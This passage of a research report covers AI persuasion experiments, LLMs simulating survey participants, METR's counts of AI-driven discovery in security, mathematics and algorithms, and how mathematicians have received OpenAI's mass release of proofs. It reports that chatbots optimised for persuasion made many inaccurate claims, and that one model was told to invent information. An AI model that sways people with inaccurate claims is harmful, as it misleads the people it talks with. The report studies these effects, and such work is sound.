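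The result only partly refutes the older account. The effect was smaller among people who said their theory was important to their view of the world, as one would expect if the belief met a need. But even among people who gave the highest rating for importance, belief fell about 6 points more than in the control group.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The conspiracy experiments mostly used one model with one set of instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on the usual 0-to-100 scale.

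| What the researchers compared | Difference in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's main training | +1.6 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, from March 2025 and August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Open models with and without a system that picked the most persuasive reply | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, and one simply to be as persuasive as possible | +2.3 |
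| Models with and without personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

The first comparison is between larger and smaller models. Larger models need more computing power for their main training, after which developers adjust a model's behaviour in a stage called post-training. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models identical post-training, and the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Size had no clear effect among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed post-training methods.

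The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training. That difference is 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The comparison shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI has not published what it changed, so it is unclear which part of post-training was responsible.

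The researchers also tried post-training methods of their own. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Adding a reward model worked better. The team trained this second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose which one to send. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

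Giving models personal information about participants made them little more persuasive, although many people had feared a much larger effect. The models received participants' initial ratings and their reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. A chatbot without it could still respond to whatever participants said, so the comparison measures the value of knowing about someone in advance. It doesn't conflict with the finding that answering a believer's own reasons helps.

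Knowing the other person's preferences seemed to matter more in a different task. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 43% of the time when those preferences were hidden from it and 94% when they were revealed. Human persuaders succeeded 37% and 54% of the time. The difference between o3's two figures was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding participants, so the experiment needs repeating.

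### Facts, and errors, in large numbers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, most of them based on established theories of persuasion. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two well-known techniques, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing links a proposal to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views.

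The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims also tended to change opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

This does not prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or write more. The estimated correlation of 0.76 is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight sets of instructions, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. In the contests with debate champions, the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a human. That fits the idea that the claims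 persuade people, but such a limit affects much more than the number of facts. A better test would hold length and tone constant and randomly vary the number of facts in a message.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals on a sample of messages, rated 81% of all claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version also made fewer accurate claims overall than the less persuasive version from August 2024.

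The researchers also used the model, instructions and other settings to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. These changed opinions by 15.9 points. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven errors per conversation, compared with about one on average across all conversations.

Errors do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it became no more persuasive. More likely, models make errors because they run out of good evidence when they try to supply a lot of it. This could also explain why the conspiracy conversations were so accurate. There are usually many true facts to cite against a false theory, but a model that must defend an assigned political position may soon run out of them.

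The link between facts and persuasion is best classed, for now, as a weak discovery. Political scientists had already proposed that people change their views in response to information, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with a familiar type of experiment, although AI let them run it on an unusual scale. The link would become a strong discovery if others confirmed that the number of facts causes persuasion and used this to explain how people persuade each other.

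### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers use AI to predict how an experiment will turn out before, or instead of, running it on people. They describe a person, such as a 45-year-old teacher who votes Republican, to a language model, show it the message being tested and ask how that person would answer. They repeat this for many simulated people in each condition. The difference in average answers between conditions is the predicted effect of the message.

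Researchers test how well language models predict experimental results by comparing their predictions with completed experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) covered 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which was as good as human forecasters' or better. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts on a study of emotions and gender. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so the ability is recent.

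Predictions that correlate highly with the true effects rank them well but can still get their size wrong. If four messages have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is double the true effect. Ranking can still save researchers a lot of work. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per message, so testing 50 messages takes about 80,000 people, not counting a control group. If a model could reliably pick out the best five, researchers would need only 8,000.

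A model may be accurate because it read about the experiments in its training data and remembers the results. Hewitt and colleagues checked this using unpublished studies, and accuracy remained high. Memorization therefore cannot explain all of the accuracy, although it remains a concern whenever researchers test a model on famous experiments.

Simulated people are also too much alike, a problem that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) raised about GPT-3.5 in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. This can make a message look far more persuasive than it is when its effect is measured in standard deviations. A 2-point effect is 0.08 standard deviations if real opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.4 if simulated opinions have a standard deviation of only 5 points.

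The method is also less accurate on some kinds of question. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 experiments in real-world settings, but had more difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, an effect depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. Explanations of persuasion often rest on such differences, so this weakness makes the method less useful to theorists.

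Realistic answers from an LLM also do not guarantee accurate estimates of a message's effect, as Li and Ji (2026) found in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. Suppose the real averages are 50 in the control group and 54 among people who read a message. A simulation that gives 52 and 51 is off by only 2 points in the first group and 3 in the second, but it predicts that the message backfires by 1 point when the real effect is a gain of 4.

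Li and Ji had three small models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical formulas fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the experiment's effects were about twice as large as the formulas' errors. Across countries, there was almost no relationship between how realistic the models' answers were and how accurate their predicted effects were.

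The models were worst at simulating behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39, and some ways of prompting the model raised it to 0.75. The models apparently simulated people as acting on what they believe. The petition experiments found a similar gap between opinion and action. A campaign that chose its messages with simulated voters could therefore pick ones that win agreement but not votes. Larger models may make this mistake less often, but researchers would need to check them against real behaviour.

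*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated samples an unreliable replacement for people and examines ways to combine model predictions with human data. This combination can make experiments cheaper, but any discovery still depends on human participants because a simulation cannot confirm its own predictions.

### Has an AI system proposed a new idea about persuasion?

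There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI system proposed a new hypothesis about persuasion and researchers then confirmed it in an experiment on people. Unpublished work may exist, particularly in companies that test advertising.

*Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about social situations, designs experiments to test them and runs the experiments without human help, but all the participants are simulated. Its developers say that none of its findings were counterintuitive. When they asked the language model to predict the results directly, its estimates of the effects were on average 13 times larger than those found in the simulated experiments. Even a surprising result would have remained a hypothesis until someone tested it on people.

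The reward model in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues learned from real changes of opinion. It could predict to some extent which replies would persuade people, and using it to choose replies made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive. But a reward model produces only a score, without a reason why one reply is more persuasive than another. The researchers found that using it led those models to make about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the gain.

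The calculation is rough, because the figure of 0.3 comes from comparing instructions, not reward models. Still, it suggests that the reward model was responding to something besides the number of facts, and nobody has yet identified what. It might be something ordinary, such as answering the participant's last point more directly. If it is a principle that specialists did not know, and other researchers confirm it and build on it, that would be a strong discovery, and the AI system would deserve part of the credit.

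## Has the overall rate of discovery risen?

AI systems can make discoveries without raising the overall rate of discovery, for example if they find software flaws that people would have found the same year anyway. Measuring the overall rate requires counting all the discoveries in a field, whether by people or AI, and comparing the count with earlier years. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did this for software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms. They found that discovery had accelerated sharply for vulnerabilities and probably accelerated for mathematics, but they found no clear acceleration for algorithms.

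No data series seems to track the overall rate of discovery in persuasion research. Nobody keeps a public catalogue of confirmed findings about how people change their minds. A count of published experiments would mostly measure how much work researchers do, not how much they discover.

### What the METR study counts

Cunningham and Rush treat any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of an existing algorithm. They plot each series over time and look for a change in slope. If a project fixed 20 flaws a year for a decade and now fixes 40, its slope has doubled, whatever the reason.

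They marked January 2026 as the date when the effects of AI might start to show. They chose it to have something concrete to look for and did not estimate it from the data. The date is reasonable, since as late as April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made any new discoveries.

We can count total discoveries without knowing who used AI. If a mathematician proves twice as many theorems with the help of a chatbot and never mentions it, the extra theorems still appear in the count. But the total can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in how people report their findings.

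AI agents collected and analysed all the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results as well as they could, but expect that mistakes remain. As of 22 November, METR's *Notes* page listed no follow-up. More recent figures come from other sources, whose counting methods sometimes differ.

### Vulnerabilities

The 2026 counts cover only part of the year, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with 2025:

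yearly rate = count × 365 / days covered

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | Yearly rate in 2026 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 3,150 | 2.5 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 580 | 2.8 times |
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 75 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 66 | 11 times |

Rates based on small counts depend heavily on the cut-off date. Half of curl's 36 vulnerabilities were published on 24 June, the last day of the count, in a release that Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes as a record. A count ending one day earlier would have given a yearly rate of about 38 instead of 75.

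Later figures support the higher rate. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the October release was due to fix 22 more vulnerabilities. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reported that an Anthropic scanning service had sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and treated 36 as ordinary bugs, partly because they had raised the threshold for the lowest severity level. They had also accepted no reports in July. Even so, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year by mid-November, a yearly rate of just over 90.

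The number of vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes has risen even more since August. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the company had shipped more than 5,100 fixes by 10 November. That is a yearly rate of about 5,900, nearly five times the 2025 total. *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,411 in October alone, more than in all of 2025.

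Most of the rise came after May 2026. Microsoft fixed 556 flaws from January to May, only 15% more than in the same months of 2025, according to monthly figures in IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026). From June to early November it fixed 4,869, nearly eight times as many as a year earlier. These sums are approximate, because the site's monthly figures add up to 270 more than the total it prints. METR's figure of 2.5 times therefore averages a small rise in spring with a much larger one in summer. Discoveries may have started to increase earlier, since Microsoft dates a flaw by when it publishes the fix.

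Across all software, the US government's National Vulnerability Database had recorded as many CVEs by early August as in the whole of 2025, which implies an annual rate about 1.7 times that of 2025. By 10 November the total had reached about 95,000, according to an executive at the security company Ivanti quoted by Krebs on Security. That exceeds the 66,000 that FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast for the whole year in its mid-year update.

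Part of this increase comes from changes in reporting. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists causes that FIRST identified besides AI, including a 449% rise in security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The security company VulnCheck also issued many more CVE numbers as it worked through a backlog of flaws that lacked them. These changes have less effect on counts for single projects such as curl.

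### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The official credits suggest that AI contributed little to Microsoft's total. Only 26 of its 1,927 CVEs (1.3%) carried any sign of AI, compared with 11% for Firefox and just under half for curl and OpenSSL.

But finders do not have to disclose AI use, and Microsoft attributes the high numbers to AI. curl had received hundreds of reports in the few months before November, and Stenberg says all of them involved AI to some extent.

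The rise also reflects more correct reports, not just more bad ones. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports to curl were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Confirmed vulnerabilities rose about eightfold over roughly the same period, so a much larger share of the reports must have been correct. This fits Stenberg's observation that invented flaws, common in earlier AI reports, had almost disappeared since the spring.

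### Severity and attacks

METR found that the number of severe vulnerabilities generally rose, but by less than the number of minor ones. In curl, however, the share of vulnerabilities rated above Low rose, from two of nine in 2025 to 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026. The October release also fixed a High-severity flaw, and the project had published only two others since 2021.

Microsoft fixed 70 critical flaws in October. It fixed 66 in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026). A year earlier, it fixed about 100 flaws of all severities in an average month. Unless about two-thirds or more of those were critical, the number of critical flaws fixed each month has also risen.

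The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly than the number of new CVEs. *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 884 that VulnCheck first identified in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 for the first half of 2026, a yearly rate only 12% higher. The number of new CVEs was 45% higher in those six months than in the previous six.

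Attackers may not exploit a flaw until months or years after it becomes public, so these lists may catch up. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. He found about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with his figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. So the extra flaws have not yet increased the number exploited soon after publication.

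Attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI. That is about the same share as for all vulnerabilities, so the low number does not mean AI is finding flaws that are less useful to attackers. Attackers usually need only one way in, and many targets install a fix before anyone attacks them. In an article on curl's latest flaws, SecurityWeek found no public report of a successful attack through any curl vulnerability, including those that people found without AI. Lists of attacks therefore reflect what attackers do with discoveries more than the number of discoveries.

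Most AI-found flaws whose details are public are weak discoveries, so the tenfold rise in curl's total is not evidence that the number of strong discoveries has risen.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians post most new papers on arXiv, a public website, before peer review. METR found that combinatorics submissions rose from an average of 368 a month in 2025 to 743 a month by July 2026. Submissions in other subfields changed by very different amounts. Cunningham and Rush do not treat submissions as a count of discoveries, because AI also makes it quicker to write a paper with little new in it.

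The Erdős list is closer to a count of discoveries, but its dates are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that Thomas Bloom's website cites, although Bloom warns against using his site this way. METR's reconstruction shows rises in 2024 and 2026, and many solutions credited to AI appeared in 2026. Cunningham and Rush have no good explanation for the first rise, and whatever caused it could also account for part of the second.

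Lists of famous problems have better dates but few solutions to count. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved two more and half of another. The old rate would produce about 1.2 solutions in that time, and would produce three or more by chance about one time in nine. METR is right to call this only a possible acceleration.

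Progress on the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, has slowed if anything. Researchers solved 13 of them by 2010 and only four more by August 2026, and none of those four solutions is credited to AI.

The largest changes since August concern the Millennium Prize Problems. METR counted one of the seven as solved, in 2002–2003, and called the series too sparse to show anything. That description is now out of date because of the autumn's results on the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis and half of the Yang–Mills problem, although the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted them.

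The lists also overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The Riemann hypothesis is on David Hilbert's 1900 list and Stephen Smale's 1998 list as well, so a single proof would change all three counts. Laboratories also target famous problems, so progress on these lists is weak evidence about the average question in mathematics.

OpenAI's October release is better evidence of a general rise because it covers so many problems. If at least half of its roughly 234 claimed full solutions are correct and new, OpenAI solved more open problems in that one release than the 111 that changed status on the Erdős website between January 2024 and August 2025. This comparison doesn't give a rate of discovery, because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty and in how people chose them, but it does make METR's "likely acceleration" look too cautious.

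### Algorithms

METR collected seven series on how efficient algorithms have become.

| Series | What it measures | Recent progress | Credit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | From 45 minutes to under two since May 2024 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train a program that classifies images | Newest record 23% faster than the last | The newest record |
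| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch, 0.6% faster |
| Gurobi | Speed of software for integer programming | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to a standard set of integer programs | Largest improvements in 2019–2020 | None |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Proven limit on the work needed for very large matrices | From 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 | None |
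| Hutter Prize | Compression of a large text file | No new record since October 2023 | None |

Integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to each route.

None of these series clearly steepens in 2026, but several could hardly have shown a change. Gurobi's figures end in 2025. New records for the Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent are so rare that a few months without one mean little. The matrix series also ends in 2024, so it omits the lower limit that researchers proved in 2026 with AlphaEvolve.

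The clearest negative result comes from the chess program Stockfish, whose yearly gain in playing strength has not grown. A tester plays every new version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same computer, so the measurements are precise and frequent. A yearly gain of 50 Elo points means that the program scores about 57% against the previous year's version.

The nanoGPT series is the most relevant to AI research. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight processors. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports 82 records that together made training 33 times as fast. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been steady since. Contestants may have used AI without saying so, so the change in pace could be partly due to AI.

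In April, METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by how original they were. Four credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none was a deep idea. One agent noticed that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. Human contestants had produced at least one strong discovery, a training method called Muon that developers have since used in much larger models. But most human records were shallow too, and four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are less original.

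### Gains inside laboratories

AI companies report efficiency gains on their own systems, and these gains do not appear in any public contest. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped raise the efficiency of its models' text generation by more than 15%.

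A 1% saving is small compared with the usual pace of progress. Two estimates that METR cites imply that the training methods behind nanoGPT have become 1.6 to 1.7 times as efficient each year since 2019. At that pace, researchers gain 1% in about a week. A single announcement therefore cannot show that progress has sped up, though many such gains together might.

Laboratories also report how much more their staff get done with AI. In a July note, METR (2026) cites a roughly fourfold increase from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and a roughly twofold one from one of METR's own studies. Both figures rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, and both sources advise caution. Anthropic has also said that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have made individual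 researchers more than twice as productive. None of these figures measures the number of discoveries. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

### Why do the fields differ?

Cunningham and Rush suggest four possible reasons: spending, secrecy, data quality, and how difficult each field is for AI models. They do not test these explanations, but the evidence favours some over others.

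Spending explains much of the rise at Microsoft. In April, Microsoft (2026) described its AI search for flaws as "limited only by available resources". On 9 July, it published *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026). The Stack's *Microsoft expands AI security tools warns busier Patch Tuesdays are ahead* reports that Microsoft had set up dedicated cloud computing to scan all of Windows. The number of fixes tripled in July.

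If money were the whole explanation, spending more should also produce rapid progress on algorithms. METR tested this on a small scale by running six agents on nanoGPT, spending more than $10,000. To estimate the budget above which people become better value than the agents, it interviewed two leading contestants and put the cost of a 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Two older models made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. The best models matched people up to a budget of about $3,000, enough for a gain of a little over 1%, and fell behind after that.

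A larger attempt had a similar result. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. These sums are tiny next to what large companies spend on security, so a bigger budget might do better. But so far, extra spending has achieved much less in this contest than in the search for software flaws.

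Secrecy could plausibly explain why public data show little progress on AI training methods. Companies profit from keeping such methods to themselves, and Anthropic has restricted how much the public version of one of its models will help build advanced language models. But progress on Stockfish has not accelerated either, and nobody has an obvious reason to hide a better version of it because it is free software. Vulnerabilities are harder to keep secret because a company has to tell users to install a fix, even if it says little about how it found the flaw.

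Poor data might hide an acceleration in mathematics, where dates are uncertain and there are few famous problems. But poor data does not explain the overall pattern. Stockfish has some of the best data and shows no change, while the total for all software shows a large rise but is hard to interpret because reporting has changed.

The remaining factor is difficulty, which, along with spending, seems to matter most. The number of separate targets may matter more than ease of checking, which cannot be the main difference because a computer can measure a chess program or a training run as automatically as it can confirm a crash. A large program contains many flaws, and a thousand agents can each find a different one. In a contest like nanoGPT, a new idea counts only if it improves on everything people have already tried. The agents' results there were good at first and then levelled off, as one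 would expect if they can find only the easier improvements. METR's apple-picking model makes this idea precise. Like security, mathematics has thousands of separate open problems, which may be why it has also accelerated.

If this is right, part of the rise in vulnerabilities found comes from a backlog of flaws that built up over decades, and the counts should fall as the backlog runs out. There was no sign of this at curl, whose maintainers said in October that they did not expect the flood of reports to ease in the next several months.

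## From results to use: checking, repair and adoption

After an AI system finds a result, people still have to check it, repair its mistakes and put it to use. The longest wait in mathematics is for somebody to read and understand the proof, while in security it is for maintainers to sort the reports and ship a fix.

### Reading the October release

The 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 are the largest test so far of how quickly people can absorb AI results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes them as raw research data, not polished papers. Many run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to work out exactly what the model has achieved. If each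 paper took two referees 40 hours each, checking them all would take about 58,000 hours, or 32 years for one person working full time. The work would also be spread unevenly, because only a few specialists can judge any given paper.

The writing makes the papers harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at, and thought they did better at citing other people's work.

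Missing citations also create work for others, who must trace where a proof's ideas came from before readers can judge what is new in it. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade.

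People can repair an unreadable proof by rewriting it. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* recounts how GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728 in early 2026, and how the mathematician Sothanaphan then turned it into an ordinary argument people could follow. Doing the same for the October release would be much harder because it covers 372 problems. Journals cannot easily take on those proofs, since Scientific American reports that editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

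### What the advisory group asked for

In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had solved more than 100 open problems, but the solutions stayed private. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to set up an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton instead. The group, AGMAI, has nine unpaid members, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. It advises any AI company that asks but cannot make decisions for the company.

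AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after receiving more than 600 replies to its request for mathematicians' views. AGMAI first asks AI laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, then advises those that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks applies. AGMAI asks for more than this when nobody understands the proof yet. A week later, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts from an unreleased model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*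 also covered the release.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Cite related ideas and write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository, where old versions stay public, and said it was exploring alternatives |
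| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave an average computing cost, and summaries of the reasoning for ten results |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems, but did not identify the failures |
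| Pay for work on understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model could not solve. Mathematicians could then see which questions are still worth their time. The list might also help establish where the questions the model did solve came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. If so, it worked more autonomously than it appears, but those results did not answer open problems in the usual sense.

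OpenAI changed its approach for three more results in late October. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI recruited outside specialists to coordinate checks of two of them. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that certain yes-or-no puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Two of the three people examining the disproof, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At their request, OpenAI published the argument and its Lean version immediately so that others could also check it.

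The physicists examining the Yang–Mills proof kept the written argument private and released only the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the code. He argues that OpenAI overstated the result. The official description of the Millennium problem excludes proofs that show a limit exists without establishing the properties the theory needs, and Woit believes OpenAI has a proof of this kind. If he is right, OpenAI has not solved the first part of the prize problem, even if the theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound. Lean cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the problem requires.

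### Should mathematicians work with OpenAI?

Two days after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a US-based professional group, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics and called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. The association also accused OpenAI of seeking AGMAI's advice while ignoring its main request.

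The association had 752 members at the time and later passed 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026). Members known as "vegetarians" pledge not to work with AI companies or use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books, while "vegans" give up AI in research altogether. Sam Raskin of Yale took the vegetarian pledge because he was unsure about occasional use of AI for simple tasks.

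In June, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration warns that AI models produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts growing pressure on reviewers, according to the Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues later signed. The letter argues that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

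Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October results began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked them above the Navier–Stokes solution. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a person who proved the result on the zeta function would instantly win a Fields Medal. Sutherland expects that most of the proofs are correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

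Much of this does not answer the critics' main complaint that too few people understand the results. A better test is whether mathematicians build on them. The unit-distance disproof led to five further papers in under three months, so an AI result can start new research when its main idea is clear and experts help to explain it. It is too early to apply this test to most of the October release.

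Practical use may take longer still. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) collects reactions to a claimed method that would lower the exponent for multiplying very large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25. Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but commentators had found no case in which the new method would be faster in practice.

The releases may also be changing what mathematicians share. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some no longer list open conjectures at the end of their papers, to keep them away from AI systems, while others publish too early for fear that an AI will reach their results first. The evidence so far is anecdotal, but if these practices become common, people and AI systems will have fewer good questions to work on, and readers will have more unfinished papers to check.

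Universities could encourage more people to check and explain results. A young mathematician who spends a year making an AI proof readable may currently get little credit for it when applying for jobs. At a Harvard meeting in October, 32 mathematicians recommended that departments change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for publication formats that suit databases and exposition, and for subject experts to guide the building of reusable formal libraries.

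### Sorting reports and shipping patches

The first of two problems AI has caused for the maintainers of curl was worthless vulnerability reports. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. His team therefore had to read more than three times as many reports to find each flaw. curl had paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, so anyone could submit a chatbot's output in the hope of being paid. The project stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

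By the spring, reports of invented flaws had almost stopped and the number of confirmed flaws was rising quickly. Closing the scheme removed a reason to send bad reports, but AI models were also improving, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the change.

The second problem is the number of good reports. A maintainer can reject an invented flaw once it is clear that the code does not behave as described, but somebody has to judge the severity of a real one, write and test a fix, and publish a warning. Many reports that turn out not to describe vulnerabilities also create work, because they describe ordinary bugs that still need fixing.

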